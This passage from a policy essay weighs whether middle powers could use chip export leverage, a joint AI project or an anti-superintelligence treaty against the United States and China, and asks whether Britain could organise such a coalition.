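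American law weakens the threat further. The Netherlands could stop EUV exports to chip makers that serve American customers, but under the foreign direct product rule it could not simply redirect the machines to China. Washington could also block the supply of the machines' American-made light source. Withholding the machines would hurt the United States, but China could offer little reward for machines it never received.

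The treaty against superintelligence is less exposed to this rule, because under it suppliers would export less. The rule is a serious danger to the joint project. Even if Europeans designed their own accelerators, TSMC would make them with American tools, and Washington could extend its controls to cover them. Pooled purchasing is also exposed, as Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings replies that stockpiles, smaller models and more chip-making in Japan and South Korea would limit the harm from a cut-off but would not close the gap in computing power.

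### The danger of speeding up the race

Supplying China with better chips would narrow the American lead and give both countries a reason to hurry. Forethought concedes that making middle powers aware of superintelligence could speed its arrival, and that a world with more strong states might have more wars and more races to hand power to badly aligned AI. But it argues that middle powers could press the United States and China to slow down, and would prevent a political failure in one country from becoming a global one. The second argument seems stronger, since a state that has just won access to the best models has less reason to ask for a pause.

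The joint project would add another frontier developer. Leicht proposes that each member appoint a senior "czar" to link the project with its government on matters that include safety, but keeps this role separate from the technical work so that it doesn't slow the researchers down. A few cautious governments might run a safer laboratory than a private company would, but they would be spending $500 billion specifically to catch up, which would make it hard for them to delay a release.

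The anti-superintelligence treaty is meant to end the race, but could speed it up if adopted late. Its drafters accept that superpowers which believe they are close to success may endure even complete economic isolation. An embargo would then encourage them to finish before their chips wore out. The drafters argue that countries should therefore adopt the treaty early, while diplomacy and trade might still be enough.

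### Who would organise a coalition

GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers want to reshape the global order but must first work out how to cooperate. Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a Straits Times column written after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Governments that depend more on Washington have more to lose by joining a coalition it dislikes.

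Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need for cooperation and that Britain should advance it. Its earlier *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) argued that Britain should build "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during its G20 presidency.

Britain has a good claim to the role because of its testing institute. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries wanted to learn from the institute's evaluation of Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners, but none of the five states.

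A coalition coordinated by Britain would probably not bargain against the superpowers. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. A government seeking their agreement is unlikely to threaten their chip supply. Britain could more easily help the Netherlands and Singapore agree on tests, incident reports and a request for notice before any cut-off.

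Suppliers came closest to joint action in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan each introduced export controls because the United States asked them to.
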